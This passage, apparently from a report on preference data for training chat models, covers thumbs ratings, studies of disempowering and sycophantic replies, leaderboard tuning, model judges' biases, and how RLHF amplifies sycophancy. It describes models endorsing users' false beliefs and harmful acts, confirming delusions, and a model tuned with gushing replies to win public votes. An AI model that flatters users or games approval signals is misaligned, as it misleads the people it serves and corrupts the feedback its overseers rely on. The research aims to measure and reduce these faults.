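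Evidence from another company suggests that the problem with thumbs data isn't limited to one update. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Anthropic's Claude that could leave users with false beliefs, or with judgements and actions that don't reflect their own values. They call this disempowerment potential. It is only potential because a transcript rarely shows what a user values or does next.

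A small Claude model first screened out conversations irrelevant to the question, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe on three scales.

| Scale | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude validates questionable beliefs or leaves misperceptions unchallenged | Claude confirms delusions or makes information up |
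| Value judgement distortion | The user regularly asks Claude for verdicts on right and wrong | The user systematically hands moral judgement over to Claude |
| Action distortion | The user regularly delegates significant but isolated decisions | The user delegates many decisions in several areas of life |

Answer A would probably count as mild or moderate reality distortion, since it leaves a mistaken figure unchallenged. Severe reality distortion potential appeared in 0.076% of 1.5 million conversations from one week of December 2025. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those about software development.

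Sharma and colleagues also used a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations to which users had given a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. On all three scales, conversations rated moderate or severe had a higher share of thumbs-up than the average for the whole set. The pattern held across subject areas, so it can't be explained alone by people clicking thumbs-up more often when they talk about relationships.

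The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already occurred. Users who showed signs of having adopted a false belief, for example by acting on it, still gave more thumbs-up than average. Users whose actions or value judgements appeared to have gone against their own values gave far fewer. Some of them had sent a message that Claude drafted and then written back that it "wasn't me". Part of that drop comes from the method, since the researchers identified these cases partly by expressions of regret, and people who regret something seldom praise it. The result for false beliefs is more worrying for anyone who hopes to improve labels by collecting ratings later, because users who don't discover the error have no reason to change their rating.

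These comparisons don't prove that users prefer the riskier answer. Only some users leave a thumbs rating, each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated a more challenging reply. Many people also have good reasons to delegate, and someone who asks for a draft of an awkward email may just want a draft. The classification can also put conversations in the wrong group for the thumbs comparison. Claude's severity ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and a conversation that Claude rates moderate and a person would call mild still counts as a match.

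### Whether a preference model corrects for this

Anthropic trains Claude using preference models, also called reward models, rather than simply training it to get thumbs-up from users. It trains these models to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Sharma and colleagues tested whether one of them would steer Claude away from disempowering answers.

The researchers had a model write 3,600 conversations that invited such answers, for example by asking Claude to validate a claim, and kept the 360 that produced them most reliably. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then wrote 32 answers to each. The researchers used best-of-N sampling, which scores N answers with the preference model and keeps the highest-scoring one. A larger N selects more strongly for answers that the preference model scores highly.

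For comparison they added two artificial selectors. One always picks an answer that doesn't support disempowerment if it can find one, and the other does the opposite. If a share p of the answers is disempowering, the chance that each selector ends up with one is:

avoiding selector: p^N

seeking selector: 1 − (1 − p)^N

With p at 50% and N at 8, these are 0.4% and 99.6%. With the real preference model, the rate stayed near its starting value as N grew, which is about what a selector that ignored the trait would produce.

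The preference model didn't reproduce the raw thumbs data's lean towards disempowering answers, which suggests that Anthropic's other criteria remove some of it. But on average it didn't mark those answers down either. A flat average can also hide large errors, if the model favours disempowering answers to some prompts and marks them down on others. The prompts were artificial and chosen to be difficult, so the test doesn't show how often ordinary users would get a bad answer.

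### How people respond to being told they are right

Thumbs data can't show what would have happened if the user had received a different answer, so finding out takes an experiment. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in the US.

Cheng and colleagues first measured how often 11 models, including GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, endorse what a user has done or plans to do. On everyday requests for advice, people endorsed the action in 39% of cases, and the models did so 48% more. The researchers also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts where the community had decided that the poster was. The models sided with the poster in 51% of these cases. They also endorsed 47% of statements describing harmful acts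 such as deception.

The paper's headline figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than people do, is probably a difference in percentage points, not a ratio. The paper's chart labels each model with its difference from the human baseline, and a ratio can't be calculated for the Reddit posts because their baseline is zero. On everyday advice, a difference of 48 points would mean that models endorse the user's action 87% of the time.

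In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in one of four disputes taken from the forum and read a reply that either sided with them or disapproved. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that Cheng and colleagues had set up either to side with them or to disapprove. The table shows the effect of the affirming reply relative to the disapproving one.

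| Outcome | Imagined disputes | Real conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being in the right | +62% and +43% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% and −21% | −10% |

Participants also rated the affirming replies 9% to 15% higher in quality across the experiments. In the live chat, participants who had talked to the affirming chatbot trusted it more and were 13% more willing to return to it with similar questions. They often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest" when it was only repeating their own view. Asking raters to reward honesty may therefore not solve the problem, because a rater can sincerely mark flattery as honest.

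Making the reply's tone warmer or more neutral had no significant effect on how people judged the dispute. Participants trusted the reply less when told an AI had written it, but it influenced them just as much. Apparently the reply's agreement with them mattered more than its tone, so correcting for style after labelling would do little to reduce its influence.

Each participant in the experiments got only one kind of reply, so nobody chose between the two, and a person who had seen both might have noticed what the affirming one left out. The experiments also had no neutral reply for comparison, because participants tended to read neutral replies as support, so some of the difference may come from people resisting the disapproving chatbot. In the live chat, participants described their own conflicts, and some may have had nothing to apologise for. Cheng and colleagues measured what people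 said they would do, not whether they did it or how the relationship fared.

Quality ratings rose while willingness to apologise fell among the same people. If those ratings were used as labels, training would favour the chatbot that made people less likely to make up with a friend.

### Tuning a model to public votes

Public leaderboards are another source of quick approval, and developers have a commercial reason to seek it. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick and advertised a second-place ranking on LMArena. An experimental version tuned for conversation had earned that ranking, not the version that developers could download. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer. It also revised its own rules and released a sample of the contests. In many of them, the experimental version had written long, gushing answers full of emoji. The downloadable version ranked far lower when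 it joined the leaderboard.

The gap between the two versions suggests that tuning can raise a model many places on a leaderboard whose voters reward formatting and dislike caution. It doesn't show that the experimental version was less useful. Meta may have made that version more pleasant to talk to as well as better at winning votes, and a leaderboard can't distinguish the two because its users vote on what they have just read. A developer could compare how useful the versions are by giving both of them tasks with known answers, or by asking users a week later which one had helped.

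Wen and colleagues had already trained a model using votes from the same site, then called Chatbot Arena. After training, people accepted 9.4 percentage points more of its answers as correct, though the answers were hardly more accurate. The doubts about their code apply to this result too, but the study was better controlled than the better-known Llama 4 case.

### Why developers still want user signals

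Ignoring users' reactions because of these problems would discard a great deal of data. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week in April 2025. If one in a thousand of them rated a single answer, OpenAI would get 500,000 ratings a week, about 12 times the number of comparisons in HelpSteer3.

Users' ratings also concern real tasks. A paid rater has to guess whether an explanation would suit a beginner, but a beginner who reads it knows. A programmer who runs the suggested code finds out in seconds whether it works, and a traveller knows that she can't walk far, even if she forgot to mention it. A developer who dismisses every thumbs-down as wounded pride will end up with a paternalistic model that lectures people.

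A thumbs-down often carries more information than a thumbs-up. Suppose 30% of answers contain a serious flaw, users notice a third of those flaws at once, and everyone who notices one clicks thumbs-down. Users also reject 5% of the good answers because they dislike what they read, and approve of everything else. Then:

P(flawed, given thumbs-down) = 0.10/(0.10 + 0.035) = 74%

P(flawed, given thumbs-up) = 0.20/(0.20 + 0.665) = 23%

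A thumbs-down raises the chance of a flaw from 30% to 74%, while a thumbs-up lowers it only to 23%, because most flawed answers still please the user. This fits OpenAI's remark that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But a thumbs-down stops being a reliable sign of a flaw when the good answer is unwelcome. If 40% of users reject a correct answer because it contradicts them, as some would with answer B, the thumbs-down ratings on such answers come mostly from people who disliked being contradicted. Developers could therefore use thumbs-down ratings to find failures and have someone check the cause before training on them, instead of adding up all the ratings as a score.

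### Signals that arrive later

A later rating can be better evidence than an immediate one, but only if the user has learned something in the meantime. After the rollback, OpenAI said it would change its use of feedback "to heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it didn't explain how it would measure that. Return visits, the obvious measure, would be a poor one. Cheng and colleagues found that people were more willing to return to the chatbot that told them they were right, so a model could keep its users for years by doing the same.

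Follow-up behaviour tied to an outcome is more useful. In the study by Liang and colleagues, people returned products that didn't meet their requirements, and those returns exposed the bad adviser when their first ratings had not. A coding assistant could record whether a programmer has kept a suggested change after a week. A tutoring service could test whether a student can solve a similar problem without help. Each of these measures can mislead, since a programmer may, for example, delete good code because the project changed, but none of them depends directly on how pleased the user felt while reading.

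Developers can also search later messages for regret, as Sharma and colleagues did, but few users come back to complain. Of 1.5 million conversations, about 270 (0.018%) showed signs that the user had acted against their own values. About 720 (0.048%) showed signs that the user had adopted a false belief, but most of those users still expressed the belief rather than regret. A reward model trained only on regret would therefore miss many of the users whom the chatbot had misled most thoroughly.

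That leaves asking people directly about something specific after enough time has passed. With her consent, a developer could write to the woman with the business plan three months later and ask how her revenue compares with the plan's forecast. If she had expected $180,000 for the quarter and took in $18,000, her reply would reveal the error even if she never found its source. Asking whether she is satisfied with the advice would be less useful, because she may blame the market and still remember answer A fondly. The developer would also have to ask whether she followed the advice, because a user who read answer B and went ahead anyway would report the same shortfall.

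## Language models as labellers

Developers now get many of their preference labels from language models. A model can compare two answers about a user's business plan in seconds, whereas few developers can wait three months for her to report her revenue. Researchers call a model in this role a judge.

### How a model produces a label

The developer sends the judge an instruction, the user's prompt and the two answers. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) includes a complete example for GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The model reads a Reddit post and two summaries, A and B, and must reply with only the letter of the summary that captures the post better, "even if neither is good". Longer instructions add principles or criteria and tell the judge to give a short explanation before the verdict.

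A single letter doesn't show how close the choice was. The researchers behind *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) therefore had a model write down its thoughts about two answers, added those thoughts to the prompt, and read off the log-probabilities l₁ and l₂ that the model would continue with "1" or "2":

P(first answer preferred) = exp(l₁)/(exp(l₁) + exp(l₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with log-probabilities in place of scores.

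Because a judge may favour an answer for its position, developers often ask the judge twice, with the answers swapped. GPT-4.1 nano slightly favoured the first answer, so its users ran their evaluation in both orders and counted a changed verdict as a tie. If the judge gives probabilities, a developer can average them. For example, if the judge gives answer A a 0.80 probability of being better when A comes first and 0.50 when it comes second, the label is 0.65. Averaging removes the effect of position but not the effect of headings, which appear in both orders.

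### From Constitutional AI to current practice

Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022) is the best-known early use of language models as labellers. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), in the second stage the model being trained writes two answers, an AI evaluator picks one, and a reward model or the policy itself is trained on these choices. Training on such labels is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF).

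In late 2023, two public datasets, UltraFeedback and Nectar, used GPT-4 instead of people as the labeller. Wang and colleagues consider this an improvement on the low-quality human labels of the time, but point out that it limits a dataset to GPT-4's accuracy, which was 86.0% on RewardBench. They note that OpenAI's terms of use restrict some commercial uses of such labels.

Judges have since become cheaper and more accurate. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested seven language models and eight typed decision models as judges. Typed decision models return a probability for each allowed option without writing text. The table shows some of the results on 439 varied user questions.

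| Judge | Picks the dataset's preferred answer | Same verdict when asked again | Cost per 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 65% | 95.4% | $7.31 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 76% | 98.2% | $2.59 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 80% | 96.4% | $7.28 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80% | 97.0% | $1.48 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 72% | 91.1% | $1.50 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 72% | 90.7% | $0.31 |
| Jev 1.13 (typed decision model) | 78% | 98.2% | $0.04 |

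The first column is only a rough guide to quality, because the questions come from datasets made for training, and some of the rejected answers may be as good as the preferred ones. The costs are easier to interpret. A rater who earns $15 an hour and skims each pair in three minutes costs $750 per 1,000 comparisons. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs about $15 for the same number, with each pair shown in both orders.

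Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists to label data, even though these companies had the strongest models. Wang and colleagues knew of no evidence on how well a model told to act as a specialist compares with a human specialist.

### Order, length and tone

To measure bias, Lukassen and colleagues started with a pair in which one answer was known to be better, changed something that shouldn't affect the verdict, and counted how often the verdict changed. They then subtracted the share of verdicts that changed when they sent the original prompt again.

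By this measure, swapping the answers changed at most 6% of verdicts for the five judges from 2026, compared with 37% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21% for GPT-4o, two older models. But developers also have to deal with random changes. Claude Haiku 5.5 and Qwen3.8-27B changed about 9% of their verdicts when asked again, so a swap could reverse up to about 15% of their verdicts in total.

The order of the answers still matters far more in some setups. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, tested three recent open models on pairs from MultiPref, whose raters often disagreed. Swapping the order of the two answers reversed 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of the models' verdicts. Jha ran compressed versions of the models locally and had them fill in a five-point scale in a fixed format, while the judges in the other study first wrote an explanation. The difference could be due to the setup or to the answers in each pair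 being closer in quality, so a developer can't assume that a low figure from one study holds elsewhere.

GPT-3.5 Turbo rewarded padding, but all five judges from 2026 marked down the better answer when it was padded. HUMAINE's raters also gave no credit for extra length. Judges that read images as well as text may differ. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found them even more sensitive to length than to order, and some strongly favoured the wordier answer.

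Judges are no less sensitive to emotional tone than before. Lukassen and colleagues used answers that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten in a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone. When the better answer had such a tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and the tone biased the 2026 language models too. The judges penalised emotional tone rather than rewarding it. However, both answers in each pair were correct and differed only in clarity and coherence. The rewriting may have affected these too, so some of the changed verdicts may have been right. A developer should still check for this bias before using a judge to label replies to grieving or anxious users, because warmth can be part of what makes those replies useful.

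Invented citations had a similar effect. The judges tended to mark down the answer that contained one, which is sensible if the source looks implausible, but Lukassen and colleagues didn't test real citations. They also didn't test formatting or a confident tone, though they cite a 2024 study in which rich formatting swayed both models and people. They also cite work on the decision model Jev, which did not favour longer answers but became 8.8 points less accurate when the worse answer was more elaborately written. The effect of a confident tone is therefore the largest gap in the evidence on model judges, given how strongly such a tone misled the raters in Hosking and colleagues' experiment.

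### A judge's preference for its own writing

Judges also tend to favour their own answers and those of related models. UltraFeedback's labels may have this bias, because they come from GPT-4, which is known to prefer its own answers and those of models trained to imitate it. A developer who uses one model both to write and to label answers could train a new model to copy the judge's habits, with no gain for the user.

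A judge's bias towards its own answers is hard to measure. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a judge that picks its own answer in 70% of pairs may be biased, or its answers may be better in those pairs. Questions with checkable answers can separate the two. If a judge favours its own wrong answer over a correct one, the quality of its answer can't explain the choice. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) describes earlier studies that used this method, and another that found a preference for related models even when the judge scored answers against a rubric. Hiding the models' names doesn't solve the problem, because a judge can still favour text that resembles its own. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) describes this as a preference for familiar text.

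### Judges against a million human choices

*LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, February 2026) contains 1.3 million human preferences between long answers to "how" and "why" questions, making it one of the largest public datasets of its kind. Most of these preferences are inferred from votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. In the dataset, a comment from these forums counts as preferred if it scored higher than another despite being posted later. People compared answers directly in two of the sources, which supplied at most about 53,000 comparisons, or 4% of the total.

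The test of judges was much smaller, at roughly 1,400 pairs. Each judge read a question and two answers and predicted which answer people preferred. GPT-4o matched the human choice 69.4% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 68.4% and Gemini 2.5 Flash 68.3%. These are older models, but newer ones may not do much better. If 70% of readers prefer one answer in every pair, a judge that always identifies the majority's favourite will match only 70% of individual choices. Prolific reached a similar limit of 66% with HUMAINE.

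Jahan and colleagues also scored the answers on nine qualities and fitted a logistic regression to the differences in scores between paired answers. The regression matched 68.3% of the human choices, about as many as the judges did. Coherence (0.59) and completeness (0.41) had the largest positive weights, while factuality had a weight of only 0.05. Voters may have paid little attention to facts, or the factuality scores may have been too noisy for an effect to be visible. Relevance had a negative weight (−0.31), perhaps because it overlapped with the other scores. Jahan and colleagues instead attribute this to relevance being nearly the same in both answers, which is less likely because it would produce a weight near zero.

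They present this regression as free of the judges' bias towards position and length. It doesn't use the order of the answers, but language models supplied several of the scores it uses, including completeness, so those scores could still carry a bias towards length.

When GPT-4o disagreed with people, it picked the longer answer 248 times and the shorter one 171 times. Gemini's split was 248 to 184, and Llama's was 232 to 199. These splits suggest a preference for longer answers but don't prove it, because they also depend on how often people preferred the shorter answer. Small misspellings that left the text readable reduced GPT-4o's accuracy by about 11% of its original value, while swapping in synonyms reduced it by less than 3%.

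Some judges also gave inconsistent preferences across pairs, choosing A over B, B over C and C over A. This happened in 4.7% of tests with GPT-4o, 12.2% with Llama and 15.3% with Gemini. Random choices would produce such a cycle 25% of the time.

### Whether model labels are better on substance

A judge that matches people's choices can predict their approval, but it may still be unable to recognise a useful answer. *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback* (2026) defines bias as any difference between the judge's preference probabilities and people's. By that definition, a judge that corrects the revenue in the business plan is biased, because 60% of the raters chose the answer that missed the error.

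Model judges can do well when the right answer can be checked, if they can reason before answering. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports results on JudgeBench, a set of difficult pairs about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code. GPT-4o picked the right answer 59.8% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini scored 74.8% at its low reasoning setting, 81.9% at medium and 86.2% at high. A model that has to answer immediately is much like a human rater with too little time, but giving the model more time costs only cents.

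In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on pairs of answers from two datasets. The models averaged 92% accuracy on pairs from RewardBench 2, which includes many questions of fact, maths and instruction following, but only 71% on safety pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF. The lower figure may partly reflect disputed labels, since people with different values can disagree about whether an answer is safe enough.

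Studies that compare language-model judges with experts have reached different conclusions. MultiPref has labels from two crowdworkers and two screened experts for each pair. When both crowdworkers agreed and both experts agreed, the two groups still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time. Jha found that all three open judges agreed with the crowd more often than with the experts. The judge with the largest gap matched the crowd on 53.8% of pairs and the experts on 46.9%, with ties allowed. The gaps for the other two were about five and four points. Jha suggests that the judges may have learned the crowd's taste from their own preference training, but hasn't tested this.

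Models came closer to experts than lay people did when rating emotional support. In *What Users Cannot See*, two model judges agreed with the average of two experts on soothing, reframing and endorsement at kappas of 0.63 to 0.72, compared with 0.41 to 0.53 for lay raters. These judges rated defined qualities one at a time, while Jha's gave an overall preference, which leaves more room for taste. The two experts agreed with each other on endorsement at a kappa of only 0.40, so there may not have been a single expert view to match. In another study of mental-health replies, *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), experts agreed so little about boundaries (an intraclass correlation of 0.087, where one is perfect agreement) that labels depended mostly on which expert gave them.

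*Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) concludes that automatic scorers already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, and that only the best human labels can improve them further. This conclusion is plausible for arithmetic and code but has little support for advice whose value depends on later events, because the model, like a rater, has to predict the outcome.

### When judges share a mistake

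High agreement between a language model and a human rater can come from a shared bias. Suppose the better-formatted answer is also the more useful one in 70 of 100 pairs. If the model and the rater both pick the better-formatted answer every time, they will agree on all 100 pairs and be wrong on 30.

Developers often ask several judges and keep only the pairs on which most of them agree. This works if the judges make different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues measured how strongly judges' errors go together and converted the result into an equivalent number of independent judges:

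effective number = n/(1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Ten judges built from five open models had a correlation of 0.21, so their votes carried about as much information as those of 3.5 independent judges. The three frontier judges had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to 1.4 independent judges.

These three judges come from different companies, and each was right on 91% to 93% of the RewardBench pairs. If two judges were each wrong on 8% of pairs and their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.64% of pairs. Hossain and colleagues found that both were wrong 7.7 times as often as expected, or on about 5% of pairs. So when one judge is wrong, a second opinion from another will also be wrong about six times in ten.

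Adding weaker judges made the errors more varied but did not guarantee better verdicts. A panel of six frontier judges and five open ones was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, but its majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, against 93.3% for the three frontier judges alone. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chat answers, found that a majority of eight judges matched human labels about as often as the best single judge (47.9% against 48.1% in one comparison, and 50.4% against 50.3% in another).

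Human raters share biases too, as those who prefer answer A do, but a mixed group usually includes some who check the sum, and their votes show up in the data as disagreement. If one language model labels every pair and misses the error, the data will show no disagreement.

### Following a detailed guideline

Apart from price, the main argument for model labellers is that they process the whole guideline for every label. A human rater may forget a rule by the end of a shift or never open the page it is on, as happened with Anthropic's warning about dead links.

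Some results support the argument. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people and a model judge checked 90 answers for violations of a written rubric. The judge agreed with the people 86.7% of the time, nearly as often as the people agreed with one another (88.9%). *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, found that a model labelled text more accurately than linguists in training and about as well as a senior researcher. This result required a carefully designed task and a team from several disciplines, and the labels were not preferences between chat answers.

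Other results suggest that a model's consistency is fragile. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* cites a study in which models followed guidelines unreliably when the guidelines were ambiguous or the case was unusual. *BenchPreS* (2026) tried using models to label whether an assistant should apply a user's stored preferences in a given situation, but the labels were inconsistent where context mattered, so it used people instead. When Jha changed only a judge model's reply format, from a structured record to a bare digit, the model gave the same verdict on only 47.2% of items.

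Detailed criteria also don't always help. Giving GPT-4o definitions of the nine qualities in LFQA-HP-1M raised its agreement with human choices only from 69.4% to 69.8%. Lukassen and colleagues found that the order of the answers biased all eight decision models they tested, even though the models were instructed to ignore it.

A model that follows a labelling guideline perfectly will also apply the guideline's flaws to every pair of answers. The HelpSteer3 guidelines list failure to catch a mistake in the user's prompt under coherence, which counts for less than correctness. A model that followed this rule would give such failures too little weight throughout the dataset, while a human rater who had forgotten the rule might choose the answer that caught the mistake.

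None of these studies directly compares models with hurried raters. A developer could do so by giving both the same guideline and the same pairs with verified answers, limiting the raters to 15 minutes per task, and counting the errors each makes.

### Sending hard pairs to people

Developers can use both people and models to label the same dataset. Miranda and colleagues created MultiPref for *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), which studies how to route each pair of responses to either people or a model. Routing helps when people and the model make mistakes on different pairs. In an invented example with 10,000 pairs, the model labels 95% of the easiest 8,000 correctly and 65% of the other 2,000. Careful people label 90% of each group correctly, taking ten minutes per pair at $15 an hour.

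| Who labels | Correct labels | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Model only | 89% | About $150 |
| People only | 90% | $25,000 |
| Model, with the hardest fifth sent to people | 94% | About $5,150 |

If the people are rushed and get only 65% of the hard pairs right, routing costs $5,000 more than the model alone and improves nothing.

The developer also has to find the hard pairs. *RLTHF* (2025) trains a reward model on a language model's labels, uses the pattern of its scores to find pairs that the language model probably labelled wrongly, and has people label those. It then retrains the reward model and repeats the process. *HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the labelling among a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a human expert, using two uncertainty thresholds set so that, with high probability, the error rate stays below a chosen limit. It cut annotation costs by 78.51%,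 but this was on general labelling tasks, where an error is easier to define than in a choice between two chat answers.

Some biased verdicts can be identified by the model's low confidence, but others can't. For most of the changes that Lukassen and colleagues tested, decision models reversed 30% of the verdicts to which they had given a probability below 0.6, and only 3% of those above 0.9. But an emotional tone or a citation in the better answer reversed even confident verdicts. A router based only on confidence would leave those verdicts with the model.

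*Skywork-Reward-V2* is the largest test of human-checked model labels. Its developers gathered 40 million existing preference pairs and kept 26 million. People first checked a small set of pairs by using search engines, running code and consulting language models, but they were not allowed to leave the decision to a model. Language models then labelled more pairs, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt. After each round, the developers looked for pairs like those their reward model had got wrong and added them to the next round.

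In a test of one round, filtering the data with language models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human checking raised it by 2.3. Adding the human-labelled examples to the language models' prompts gained 0.9 points over plain model labelling. A second experiment varied how the people worked:

| What the human checkers had | Gain over the starting model |
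|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 points |
| Also a description of the task and a guideline for that pair | 1.1 points |
| Also search, language models and the full checking procedure | 3.2 points |

The same people labelled a different set of pairs for each row, and the choice of set alone changed results by up to 0.6 points. The difference between the first two rows may therefore not be real, but the third row clearly differs from both. People who only read the two answers improved results only slightly more than the language models did, which suggests that human labels were better because people checked the answers, not because of human taste.

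The finished reward model was also less affected by style than the one trained on HelpSteer3's English data. Its accuracy on RM-Bench fell by 10.5 points between the easy and hard items, while the HelpSteer3 model's fell by 21. The two models also differ in their base models and amount of training data, so the checking may explain only part of the difference.

At full scale, people no longer looked at individual pairs. A pair could stay in the dataset without a new label if the reward model gave the answer already marked as preferred a probability above 0.5. Only mismatches went to a language model. If the business plan came with a label for answer A, and the reward model gave A a probability of 0.6, the pair would pass this check without anyone redoing the sum.

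## How training enlarges a bias in the labels

If 60% of labels favour answer A, a chat model trained on them can end up writing answers like A far more than 60% of the time. Training keeps pushing the policy towards the better-scoring answer, and only the penalty β limits how far it moves.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) enlarges a bias in the labels. If raters lean towards answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to score those answers higher. Optimisation then makes the policy more likely to produce them.

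### A small gap and a weak penalty

The formula that DPO relies on shows how far the policy moves:

new probability ∝ starting probability × exp(r/β)

In HUMAINE, the controlled odds ratio of 1.12 for flattery corresponds to a win rate of 52.8% and a reward gap of 0.113. If half of the starting model's answers are flattering and nothing else affects the reward, training with β at 0.1 multiplies the odds of a flattering answer by exp(0.113/0.1), or 3.1, which raises their share of answers to about 76%. With β at 0.05, the share rises to about 91%.

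| Flattering answers at the start | β = 1 | β = 0.1 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 52.8% | 75.6% | 90.6% |
| 10% | 11.1% | 25.7% | 51.7% |
| 1% | 1.1% | 3.0% | 8.9% |

If the model starts out giving both kinds of answer equally often, a β of 1 reproduces the raters' own split, and any smaller β exaggerates it. A standard reward model is more likely to learn the pooled odds ratio of 1.33, and with β at 0.1 the trained model would then give the favored kind of answer 95% of the time. With the business plan's gap of 0.41 and the same β, 98% of answers would miss the error.

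In real training, flattery competes with other rewards. In HUMAINE, an answer that was one standard deviation better on substance gained 0.247. If each flattering answer were one standard deviation worse on substance, it would trail by 0.134 overall, and with β at 0.1 the same training would cut flattery from 50% to 21%. But flattery and substance were almost uncorrelated in HUMAINE, so a policy can often earn both rewards by keeping the substance and adding a compliment.

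### When agreement grows

The example gives every flattering answer the same score. Real scores vary, so Shapira and colleagues compare groups of answers to prompts in which the user states or implies a false belief. Let a be 1 if an answer endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it, and let p be the share of the starting model's answers that endorse it. Then:

change in p = Cov(a, exp(r/β))/Z = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

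Here Z is the average of exp(r/β) over all the starting model's answers, m₁ is the average over those that endorse the belief, and m₀ is the average over those that correct it. Sycophancy on a prompt grows exactly when the covariance is positive, which means that endorsing answers get the larger weights on average. (In the paper, β stands for the inverse of the penalty used here, so a larger β there means stronger optimisation.)

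When optimisation is weak, the condition becomes simpler:

change in p ≈ p(1 − p) × Δ/β

The mean gap, Δ, is the average reward of endorsing answers minus that of correcting answers. If Δ is positive, a little optimisation increases sycophancy. The size of the increase also depends on p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the model gives an endorsing answer. This factor is zero when the model always corrects the user, because there is no sycophancy to amplify, and largest when the model endorses and corrects equally often.

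Strong optimisation can favour the type of answer with the lower average score, because the exponential gives most weight to the highest scores. Suppose endorsing answers start with a 50% share and all score 1, while nine in ten corrections score 0 and the rest score 5. Endorsing answers have the higher average, 1 against 0.5, and with β at 10 their share rises to 51%. Lowering β to 2 reduces it to 44%, and lowering β to 1 reduces it to 15%, because the policy increasingly produces the rare excellent correction. Strong optimisation can also favour sycophantic answers when their average score is lower, if a few of them score extremely well.

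### From raters' choices to the reward gap

The gap comes from mixed pairs, in which one answer endorses the belief and the other corrects it. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices exactly, Δ equals the average, over these pairs, of each pair's log-odds that a rater picks the endorsing answer.

Δ can be negative even when endorsing answers win most comparisons. For example, if nine in ten endorsing answers beat a correction 60% of the time and the tenth wins only 1% of the time, endorsing answers win 54% of all comparisons. But their average log-odds of winning is 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so weak optimisation would reduce sycophancy.

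If the formula doesn't fit exactly, Shapira and colleagues can guarantee a positive Δ only when the raters' average log-odds exceeds ε/(δ(1 − δ)). Here ε is the average error in the predicted probabilities, and all the probabilities lie between δ and 1 − δ. With an error of two percentage points and probabilities between 10% and 90%, the threshold is 0.22. An average log-odds of 0.113 could still produce a positive Δ, but the theorem wouldn't guarantee it.

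The analysis also assumes unlimited labels, a reward model that can fit any pattern, and a policy that reaches the optimum. Real training meets none of these assumptions, so the percentages in the table above illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions for a given run.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that the bias is strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also labels the answers, because a rater who shares the prompt's misconception will prefer answers that confirm it. Users of LMArena and HUMAINE label answers to their own prompts. The paper doesn't test this, but a developer could by having other people relabel the same pairs.

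### Gaps in public reward models

To see how common such gaps are, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added either a user's suggested answer or a challenge such as "Are you sure?" For each prompt, they generated 64 answers with an instruction to support the user's stance and 64 with an instruction to be accurate. They then scored the answers with public reward models that had about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and were all trained on human comparisons.

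The reward models favoured correction on most prompts, but on roughly 30% to 40% they gave a higher average score to the answers that supported the user, which encouraged sycophancy. This share was similar across the reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the model's first answer.

The next test used best-of-N sampling on a chat model fine-tuned only on example answers. As the reward model chose from more answers, its picks became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative gap. Part of this result follows from the method, because the same reward model sorted the prompts and picked the answers. But other models had written the answers used to sort the prompts, so the gap measured on their answers predicted how selection would shift the chat model's answers.

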